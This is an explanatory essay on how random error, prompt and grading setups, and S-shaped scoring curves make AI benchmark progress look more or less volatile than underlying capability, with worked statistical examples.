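# How measurement error and scoring rules distort the apparent volatility of AI benchmark progress

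## What a benchmark series records and why it can jump

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A tester gives the tasks to a model, marks its answers and reports a score, usually the percentage it got right. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs to fix in real software or, on the mathematics test FrontierMath, research-level problems that mathematicians chose as likely to be too hard for AI. The scores of successive models on one test, in order of release date, form a benchmark series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extrapolating such series as an established way to forecast AI, although on many tests built to last for years, models have come close to the maximum score within months.

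A full series, which includes every new model, zigzags because many new models are cheaper or weaker than the best one already on sale. Forecasters who care about the best available system keep only the models that set a new record when released, and call the result a frontier series. The research group Epoch AI publishes one for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on this index in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed six days later with 150.0, then DeepSeek-V3.2 with 146.5, then GPT-5.2 Pro with 155.1. Within 23 days, the full series drops by more than six points and then climbs by more than eight, while the frontier series rises once, by two points. The drop in the full series reflects differences between firms' products, not a decline in any model.

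Even a frontier series reflects both progress and the effects of how it is measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", while Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the same model on trend on the ECI. Both can be true, because scores can leap on many tests while the underlying capability rises at its usual pace. The reverse can also happen.

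### From past changes to the odds of a leap

The odds of a sudden jump matter for safety planning. Abrupt gains across many tasks create risks that are harder to mitigate than those from smooth gains, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Nobody has a theory that predicts breakthroughs, so forecasters look at how large past changes were and how often large ones occurred.

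The trend in a benchmark series is the average change from one release to the next. The variance is the average squared difference between each change and the trend. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of those differences in the same units as the changes. Forecasters call this standard deviation volatility. A jump is a change that is large compared with the volatility.

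To estimate the odds of a change of a given size, a forecaster fits a probability distribution to the observed changes. The most familiar is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which arises when many small independent influences add up. About 95% of its values lie within two standard deviations of the average, and only about one in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above it. The far end of a distribution, which contains the rare, large changes, is called the tail.

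A small difference in volatility greatly changes how often large gains occur. Suppose a series gains 2 points per release on average. A gain of 5 points or more should occur about once in 740 releases if the volatility is 1 point, but about once in 15 if it is 2 points.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this method out for the costs of 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

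y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the steady trend and n(t) is a normally distributed shock whose standard deviation is the technology's volatility. The model produces a set of probabilities rather than a single guess. For solar modules, it gave a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. Each shock in a random walk shifts every later value, so the uncertainty after four steps is twice the uncertainty after one. This fits a real discovery, because later products keep it, but not a measurement error, which the next measurement need not repeat.

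Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, fitted a related model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. The model implied that about one in 50 records brings a gain ten times the recent size. They first converted scores to log-odds, which deals with part of the scoring problem described below. But their equation has a single error term, so a lucky run and a breakthrough widen the fitted spread in the same way.

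Other forecasters estimate the odds of a jump from technologies outside AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the past rate. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining 2 units a year, a new product at 800 units delivers 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Across 38 technological trends, an average of 1.4% of new data points were clear discontinuities of 100 years or more. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound.

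Less formal estimates also use past changes. The 2025 forum post *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* considers whether the time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model can usually complete, could rise a thousandfold within six months. It compares the size of that leap with two earlier breakthroughs and puts the odds below 2%, then raises them to about 3% to allow for unknowns.

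### The measurement equation

All these methods need changes in capability, and a benchmark series supplies changes in scores. One equation links the two:

score = g(θ) + setup effect + random error

θ (theta) is latent capability, the unobserved quantity that the test is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because an ability such as mathematical skill has no definite metric. The scoring curve, g, gives the average score that a model with a given capability would get under fixed, ideal test conditions. The setup effect is the amount that the prompt, tools, agent software, time limits and grading add to or subtract from that score. Random error is the part of the score that would change on another run or with another draw of questions, and its typical size is the standard error, s. The setup effect and random error together make up the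 measurement error.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) uses nearly the same equation but puts the prompt, the computing budget and the judge inside the curve. That version is more accurate, because better tools may add ten points to a middling model's score and nothing to the score of a model already at 99%. The additive version is easier to work with and introduces little error over a small part of the scale.

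Subtracting one release's equation from the next release's shows what an observed change contains:

observed change = [g(θ₂) − g(θ₁)] + change in setup effect + change in random error

The true change, θ₂ − θ₁, does not appear on its own in this expression, and each of the three terms can produce false movement.

Random error is the simplest case. Variances of independent errors add, so if two scores each have a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of about 1.4s. In the earlier series, which gains 2 points per release with a true volatility of 1, a standard error of 1.2 points in each score is enough to double the apparent volatility to 2 and turn a one-in-740 event into a one-in-15 event.

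In Epoch AI's frontier series, seven models set records between October 2025 and June 2026. The largest step was 3.2 points, to GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7, which has a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. All seven steps were smaller than the width of the interval around the new record. Some may still reflect real improvement, because errors that two models share cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but no single step in that run supports a strong conclusion.

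Repeating a test does not average out the effect of a change in setup. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once testers prompted them to work step by step. In a series that compares models, this gain is a setup effect, because the model was the same before and after, but someone asking what the model can do at its best would count it as new information about θ. Leaked test questions and training aimed at a particular test also cause persistent errors, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes as systematic bias rather than pure noise.

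### Seven equal steps

The scoring curve can create a surge with no error present at all. Imagine seven releases, each exactly one unit of θ better than the last, and a test whose scoring curve is logistic, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

g(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αθ))

The discrimination, α, sets how steeply the score rises with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve in the method behind the ECI, adding a term for each benchmark's difficulty. The table gives the scores for two values of α.

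| Release | θ | Score, α = 1 | Gain in points | Score, α = 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | – | 0.2% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 2% | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 12% | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 50% | 38 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 88% | 38 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 98% | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 99.8% | 2 |

Progress in θ is perfectly steady, so its volatility is zero. But the scores on the first test look like a surge followed by a stall, with an apparent volatility of about 7 points. On the second test, the same seven models seem to jump from near failure to near mastery in two releases. Some scoring rules distort the curve further, such as exact-match scoring, which gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. Fitting a normal distribution to the raw gains would also produce poor forecasts. On the first test, the average gain of 15 points would put the eighth model's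 expected score at 110%, which is above the maximum.

A change in setup adds to the distortion. If the tester gives only the fourth model better tools, and they add 6 points, its score on the first test rises to 56%. The gains before and after it change from 23 points each to 29 and 17, so a chart shows a breakthrough followed by a slowdown.

Equal gains in points can also reflect unequal gains in capability. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. The score on the first test also rose 23 points, from 27% to 50%, between release 3 and release 4. On the first test's curve, that rise takes one unit of θ, while a rise from 2% to 25% takes 2.8. If FrontierMath followed the same curve and the setups were alike, the raw score would understate the gain in capability.

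Near the top of the scale, even a large improvement adds few points. A model three units better than release 7, a leap three times the usual size, would gain less than 5 points on the first test. Testers call this saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish better models. The bottom of the scale has the same effect. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

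Averages also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. If a model gains 60 points on one of 20 benchmarks and its other scores don't change, the average rises by 3 points. Overall scores can therefore be fairly predictable even when scores on individual tasks are not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes this pattern in the research on scaling.

The example assumes that θ has equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has this property, so talk of a "big leap" has no firm meaning. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, similarly criticizes people who infer speed-ups from benchmark charts. The objection is serious, and choosing a scoring curve does not answer it, because that choice is what makes the units equal. The objection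 still allows the narrower claim that a jump that appears under every reasonable scoring curve is better evidence than one that depends on a single curve.

### A one-off jump or a new slope

A series can rise above its trend through a one-off jump or a change of slope. Suppose a series has gained 1 unit per release and is now at 3. After a one-off jump, its next three values might be 7, 8 and 9, with one gain of 4 before it returns to its old pace. After a change of slope, they might be 5, 7 and 9, with no outsized gain but twice the old pace from then on. Both reach 9 at the same release, but ten releases later the first is at 19 and the second is at 29.

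A jump and faster progress can also occur together. AI Impacts estimates that the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, found in 1987, beat the previous temperature trend by 140 years. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. After the invention of the printing press, book production made two jumps, each worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

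Epoch AI reports that the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 for other models. When Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index in November 2026, the website Globaia asked whether the rise was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. One new record cannot show which kind of break has occurred, so only later releases can answer that question.

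### The order of work

Turning raw scores into a defensible estimate takes five steps, and their order matters. The first is to measure the random error, because without s we can't tell whether a three-point gain needs an explanation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed how to do this by testing 22 language models on three benchmarks and using statistical models to divide the variance in scores into its sources.

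The next step is to fix the test conditions or estimate how much each difference in setup changes the score. This is seldom easy with published scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The third step is to choose a scale on which equal gains in capability count equally, as far as any scale allows. It makes sense to model the series over time only after this step, separating lasting changes from temporary errors and jumps from changes in slope. The tail comes last because it depends on a few extreme observations, which are the most likely to contain any error left over from the earlier steps.

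## Measuring the random error in a score

The random error in a score comes from the draw of questions and from the model's answers. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a textbook identity, the law of total variance:

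total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. Prediction variance is the variance of its marks on a single question, averaged over all the questions. If A is the mark, x the question and ε the chance element in the answer, the same law reads:

Var(A) = Varₓ[E_ε(A)] + Eₓ[Var_ε(A)]

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the total is easy to calculate. A model that gets a share p of answers right has a total variance of p(1 − p) per question, so its standard error on N questions is:

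s = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A model that scores 70% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. On 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 54% to 86% with 30 questions and from about 66% to 74% with 500.

### What repeated runs can reduce

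Suppose the 70% model always solves 60% of the questions, never solves another 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its prediction variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, because only its results on the last group vary. Its data variance is 0.16, and the two add up to 0.21.

Running the whole test R times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by R but leaves the data variance alone:

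s = √((data variance + prediction variance / R) / N)

On 500 questions, the standard error falls from 2.05 points with one run to 1.84 with five. More runs could not bring it below 1.79.

Some testers run a test several times and report the spread of the scores as the error bar. In this example, the spread would be 1 point, half the true standard error, because every run uses the same questions. Wang makes this criticism of the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands.

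The smaller figure is correct if only those particular questions matter. Wang's examples of such cases are a driving test with a published list of questions and a famous open problem in mathematics. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure a wider ability, so the data variance counts too. When a model always gives the same answers, the data variance is the only variance left. If one such model gets 50 of 100 questions right and another gets 52, the second may have been luckier with the questions, since the number right has a standard deviation of 5.

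Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. They ran each model five times on every problem with each of two prompts, for 15,840 marked answers in total. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so repetition had little variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Repetition would probably narrow the error bar more at a higher temperature.

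### Comparing two models on the same questions

The difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.4s only if their errors are independent. Successive models usually answer the same questions, and similar models tend to find the same questions hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

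The covariance, Cov, is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

Suppose a second model has exactly the same chance of success on every question as the 70% model. The data variance then cancels, and the two prediction variances add up to 0.10. On 500 questions, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 if each had been tested on different questions. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard error to less than half a point. In practice, models differ in which questions they are likely to get right, so some data variance always remains.

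Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that accuracy predicted the total noise. On most tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score, s. A reader with only the published totals can therefore use s for the difference instead of 1.4s, if both models answered the same questions.

A simple statistical model accounts for this pattern. If most questions are either easy or hard for a given AI model, its success rates roughly follow a U-shaped curve called the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. Half of the total variance is then data variance and half is prediction variance. In a comparison of two well-matched models, the data variance cancels and the two prediction variances add up to p(1 − p), the total variance for one model.

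Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the data was typically less than half of that from the predictions. It was about a sixth as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software. One exception was the programming test CRUXEval, where data noise exceeded prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 but not at 0.8. The total noise barely changed between the two temperatures.

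Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, assume models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
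| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang's advice to average over many runs is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that repetition helps little, because they measured different errors. Zhou and colleagues measured the error in one model's score, which comes mostly from variation between questions. Wang measured the error in the difference between two scores, where much of that variation cancels. In the example above, the data variance is three times the prediction variance for a single score and zero for the difference.

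Even with pairing, a test can be too small to separate models with similar scores. Zhou and colleagues compared their 16 models on the same problems and could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard at the 95% level. Pairing also requires the marks for each question, and many developers publish only the total.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model with two agent programs (the software that lets a model use tools) at two temperatures, with ten runs for each of the 12 combinations. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much noise, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement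 takes 36.

Those figures cover only prediction noise. One of the combinations averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for s gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that score, so about half of the variance came from prediction noise, as the Beta model implies.

In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues ran each setup 30 times on six tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnet writing. They compared 12 models, and also compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, such as working step by step or searching through several possible solutions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model did so in 88%. Comparing a single run of each could therefore reverse the ranking.

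A win rate depends on both the gap between two systems and the noise. If run scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 77% win rate means that the average gap is about as large as the standard deviation of a single run. The result shows that systems with similar performance are hard to rank, but it does not show that scores in general are nearly random.

*Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, reports much steadier scores. It tested six models three times on each benchmark and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on large tests, but it averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 on a test with 100 questions about long documents. Three runs give only a rough estimate of any one standard deviation, and the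 true value could plausibly be half the estimate or six times as large. Still, the pattern across many benchmarks fits the rule that small tests are noisier.

Scores vary more when the grading varies too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tool-use tasks graded by a language model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task's result were independent of the others, the standard deviation could be no more than about 4.7 points. The excess is small enough to be chance, but something such as a slow server may also have affected many tasks in the same run.

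### Related questions and small tests

The formula for s assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage or program, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapted the usual remedy, clustered standard errors, to language-model tests. If each cluster has m questions, and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of:

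1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a test has 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages, and ρ is 0.5. The variance triples, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 2.0 points to 3.5. The test is only as precise as one with 167 unrelated questions.

Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Zhou and colleagues had 495 answers from each model with each prompt, but these came from only 99 problems. Treating the answers as independent would make the error bar about half as wide as it should be for a claim about programming problems in general, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

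Averages over several tests have a similar problem, because the choice of tests is also a matter of chance. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four models the same question-answering test in several languages. Depending on the model, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, while the random error within a language averaged only 0.7 to 1.5 points. If a multilingual average adds or drops a language between two releases, the average can easily shift by more than the error from sampling questions and answers.

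The rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors also fails on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The failure is obvious near the top of the scale, where a model that gets 29 of 30 questions right would have an interval from 90% to 103%. A model that gets all 30 right would have a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly.

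The Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, avoids both problems. It gives 83% to 99% for 29 correct answers out of 30, and 89% to 100% for all 30. The choice of interval matters for frontier series because record-setting models often score near the maximum, where the simple formula most understates the error.

### Numerical and infrastructure noise

In practice, some prediction noise remains even when testers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which may change everything it writes afterwards.

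Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs at temperature zero on a bug in the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. The run that went on to search a single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the one that searched a whole directory succeeded. Across their experiments, temperature zero made runs diverge later but did not reduce the variation in scores. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who uses it to reduce noise may measure a weaker system.

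Agents that work in a computer environment face more sources of noise, because slow servers and downloads use up their time. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) identified two causes of delay on Terminal-Bench 2. The service running the model sometimes responded slowly or needed repeated requests, and tasks running on the same machine shared its network connection. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. That increase came from changing the setup, and the random error from slow servers under fixed limits may be much smaller.

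Still, many results depend on the time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on a revised version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the agent program. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long. The paper also cites 2026 measurements by Anthropic in which changing only the infrastructure configuration shifted scores on agentic coding tests.

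A slow server can affect every task in a run, so adding tasks does not average out the error. Repeating the test helps only if the runs take place under different conditions, for example on different days. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from the choice of prompt and grader also does not shrink as the number of questions grows.

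Some technical failures leave no result. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. Gupta and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting every technical failure as a wrong answer, but their scores then partly measure the reliability of the equipment.

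### Differences between training runs

A developer who trained the same model twice would get two slightly different models, because training starts from random numbers and usually presents the data in a random order. A model's scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint, or saved version, to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied these effects by training 20 small models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting numbers and ten only in the order of the data.

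Over the last 30 checkpoints of training for models of this size, scores on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points. Benchmarks with more variation among the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between training runs. To save compute, researchers can therefore use the final checkpoints instead of training many copies of a model, at least when comparing how noisy different benchmarks are.

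Part of this variation is real. If one checkpoint is better than another, repeated testing will not make the advantage disappear. In the measurement equation, the difference belongs to θ, the latent capability, and not to the random error. Wang found that on one question-answering test, models that differed only in their training seed produced more statistically significant differences than measurement noise alone would explain, but on another test they produced fewer.

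But a lucky training run doesn't show that training methods have improved, because a developer who repeats the same recipe from scratch has no reason to expect the same luck. A forecaster should therefore treat variation between training runs as noise when estimating how fast methods improve, but keep it in the series when tracking the capability of released models. The size of this variation is hard to determine for the largest models because few developers can afford to train several copies, and results from models with a billion parameters may not carry over.

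## Allowing for prompt wording, answer extraction and test setup

A score also depends on how the tester words the prompt and reads the answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that testers can check whether a result is robust by changing the wording, whereas re-running the test shows only whether the result is repeatable.

Many changes to a prompt leave the task the same, such as replacing the colon after the word "Answer" with a dash, labeling the options with numbers instead of letters, or writing "choose" instead of "select". These changes can still affect a score in two ways. They can change which answer the model gives, because it predicts each word from all the text before it. They can also affect the grading. Many tests use a parser, a short program that searches the model's text for an answer in an expected form, such as a letter after the words "Final answer:". If the new prompt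 leads the model to write the same answer in another form, the parser may mark it wrong.

Parsers can fail because of minor formatting differences. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a multilingual mathematics test whose parser assumes English number formatting, so it can reject correct answers that use French or German separators. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro found an answer in over 95% of outputs for most models, but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces.

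### The 76-point spread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They wrote the prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in ten equivalent formats each and measured the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. On another, labelling two sentences A and B instead of I and II raised it from 36% to 61%.

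Sclar and colleagues mostly took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so a parser did not cause these differences. But this method can also miss what a model would have written. A model about to write "The answer is B" may give little probability to "B" as its first word, and the ranking of the options then means little.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) later tested far more prompts, collecting 250 million answers from small open models with up to eight billion parameters. It combined six ways of labelling options, seven separators, six option orderings, 13 instruction wordings, and prompts with and without solved examples, for more than 6,500 versions of each question. The model OLMoE scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. That range reflects more than formatting, because one ordering always put the correct option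 first, which favours a model that tends to pick the first option. Instruction wording had a smaller effect, moving the model Mistral's score by 8 points after averaging over the other variations.

The spread between the best and worst scores also grows with the number of prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the expected spread is about three standard deviations with ten prompts and more than seven with 6,500. The standard deviation between prompts (τ, tau) does not grow this way, so it is the better figure to use in a time series.

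### How much of the effect comes from grading

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that most reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and graded the answers in two ways. The first used traditional rules, either comparing probabilities or extracting the answer from the text. The second used a language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer.

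On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent between templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics test MATH, the traditional grader could already recognise equivalent formulas and was about as stable as the judge, so a good parser can also solve much of the problem.

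The models were still somewhat sensitive to the template. When human graders checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same mark on only 73% of questions, and on only 52% for the difficult science test GPQA. The total score can still be stable, because a model gains some questions and loses others when the template changes. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the mark varied on 14% of questions. If those questions flip independently, and at most half the time, the variance is at most 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035 per question. Over the full test of 1,172 questions, that gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points, the same as the measured figure. With a good grader, then, changing the template had about the same effect as ordinary prediction noise.

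Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reached a similar conclusion about grading from 140,000 answers. The study tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five wrappers, which are instructions about the form of the answer. For each task, it took the gap between the best and worst wrapper:

| Model | Average gap in accuracy | Average gap in share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|
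| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 points | 0.3 points |

One wrapper asked for JSON, a standard data format, with no extra markup. Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with code-block markup. The parser could read only 3% of them, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations, a 10-point fall in the share of readable answers went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. The test also limited answers to 24 tokens, which probably made failures more common, since a model that reasons first can run out of tokens before it answers. At the other extreme, random error alone could account for much of Qwen's 2-point gap.

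There is also evidence that grading does not account for all of the variation in scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It altered the questions without changing their meaning, from rephrasing them to adding typing errors, and recorded how far scores fell on the worst version for each kind of change. The drops averaged 2.6 points for Claude, 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 11.5 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

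These figures overstate the effect on a normal benchmark series, because testers don't usually add typing errors, and the worst result from several versions is always partly bad luck. Rephrasing alone lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The swings of 50 points or more in recent studies come mostly from grading. The models' own sensitivity usually moves a well-graded score by a few points, which still matters in a series that gains 2 points per release.

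### Judges need the same checks

A judge model is part of the test setup, and the wording of its prompt can change the result. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges to assess 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. They also repeated each wording to separate the effect of rewording from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Beyond that inconsistency, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger judges were not consistently more stable.

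These judges lacked the answer key that Hua and colleagues gave theirs, and a key makes judging much easier. When Hua and colleagues replaced one judge with another on ARC-Challenge, no model's average changed by more than 0.8 points. A judge with a key is therefore a reasonable choice for questions with definite answers. For essays or summaries, a new prompt that makes the judge stricter can shift a whole series, because most of the changed verdicts go the same way.

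The software around the judge also affects how consistent its ratings are. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same coherence prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 twice. It repeated its rating 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time through an agent program that sent the items in batches.

### Three patterns in a time series

The effect on a series depends on when the setup changes. If every release gets a new prompt, the prompt effect acts like additional random error. With independent errors, the observed volatility is:

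observed volatility = √(true volatility² + 2(s² + τ²))

The earlier series gains an average of 2 points per release, with a true volatility of 1 point. A standard error (s) of 1.2 points doubled its apparent volatility to 2 points. If τ is 2 points, the apparent volatility rises to 3.4 points. A gain of 5 points or more would then seem to occur about once in five releases, although the true volatility implies once in 740. Adding questions reduces s but not necessarily τ.

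Using one fixed prompt for every model removes any effect that all models share, but it still favours some releases over others. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works for one model correlates only weakly with how well it works for another. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

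When all testers adopt a new setup at once, the series of scores makes a single step and then continues at its old pace, just as it would after a real one-off jump. If testers switch one by one, the same change is spread over several releases and looks like faster progress.

The third pattern arises if sensitivity falls as models improve. Suppose τ is 3 points in the first half of a history and 0.5 in the second, while the true volatility stays at 1 and s at 1.2. The apparent volatility falls from 4.7 to 2.1, although progress is no steadier. A forecaster who pools both halves estimates a volatility of 3.6, which is too high for the present and makes a large new gain look more ordinary than it is.

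It is uncertain whether sensitivity really falls. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude lost much less than Llama 3.1 8B, but they reject the idea that scale solves the problem, and GPT-5 lost more than some open models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports an older comparison in which the standard deviation between prompts was 13 points for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 16 for the largest. Sensitivity measured in points can also fall simply because scores approach the maximum. On the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, a prompt effect of 0.4 units of θ moves a 50% score by 10 points but a 95% score by less than 2. It is safer to estimate τ separately for each period than to assume a trend.

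### Sampling prompts

The remedy for prompt effects is to test each model with several prompts. The tester should write them before seeing any scores, use the same set for every model, and report the mean and standard deviation. About a dozen may be enough, since Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge with 12 templates and with more than 100. With K prompts, the standard error of the mean score is roughly:

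√(s² + τ²/K)

If s is 1.2 points and τ is 2, using five prompts instead of one reduces the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.5. In the example above, five prompts per release would reduce the apparent volatility from 3.4 to 2.3.

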